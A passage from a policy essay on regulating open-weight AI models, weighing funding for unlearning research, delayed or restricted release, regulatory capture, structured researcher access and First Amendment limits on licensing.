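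Even if American models become safer, attackers can choose whichever available model is most useful, so funding reduces the risk only if other developers also adopt the new methods. Hedlin suggests sharing them with China, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Chinese developers might be receptive. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July 2026 speech, and that China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

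Restricting release in one country has the same weakness, since a comparable model may soon appear elsewhere. But even a few months' delay can help in computer security, where defenders can use a closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good open one. The same delay would do less to prepare hospitals for a new pathogen.

The best argument for restriction is that a government can't reverse a decision to allow a dangerous model, but it can delay a safe one and allow it later, with some loss of research and business. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) nevertheless opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He favours mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

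Amodei's company sells access to closed models, so it could benefit from stricter treatment of open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. A regulator could reduce this danger by testing each model before unlearning. If skilled testers can't get the model to give serious help with a weapon, the developer should not have to prove anything about unlearning. Most small developers would then avoid the expensive tests of unlearning.

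There are also options between publishing the weights and withholding them. *Beyond the Binary* proposes giving the weights of some powerful models only to researchers whose credentials the developer has checked, as UK Biobank does with health data. Other researchers could experiment with a model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Both options cost money to run, and a single leak could defeat the first. *Beyond the Binary* also raises the question of whether some future models will be too capable for any safe form of open release. In the United States, a licensing system might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

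Governments can fund research and restrict the most dangerous releases at the same time. If a model, before unlearning, could seriously help someone make a weapon, its developer should have to supply evidence at least as strong as Norwell's second statement before publishing the weights. Judging by current results, few developers, if any, could do that with unlearning alone.
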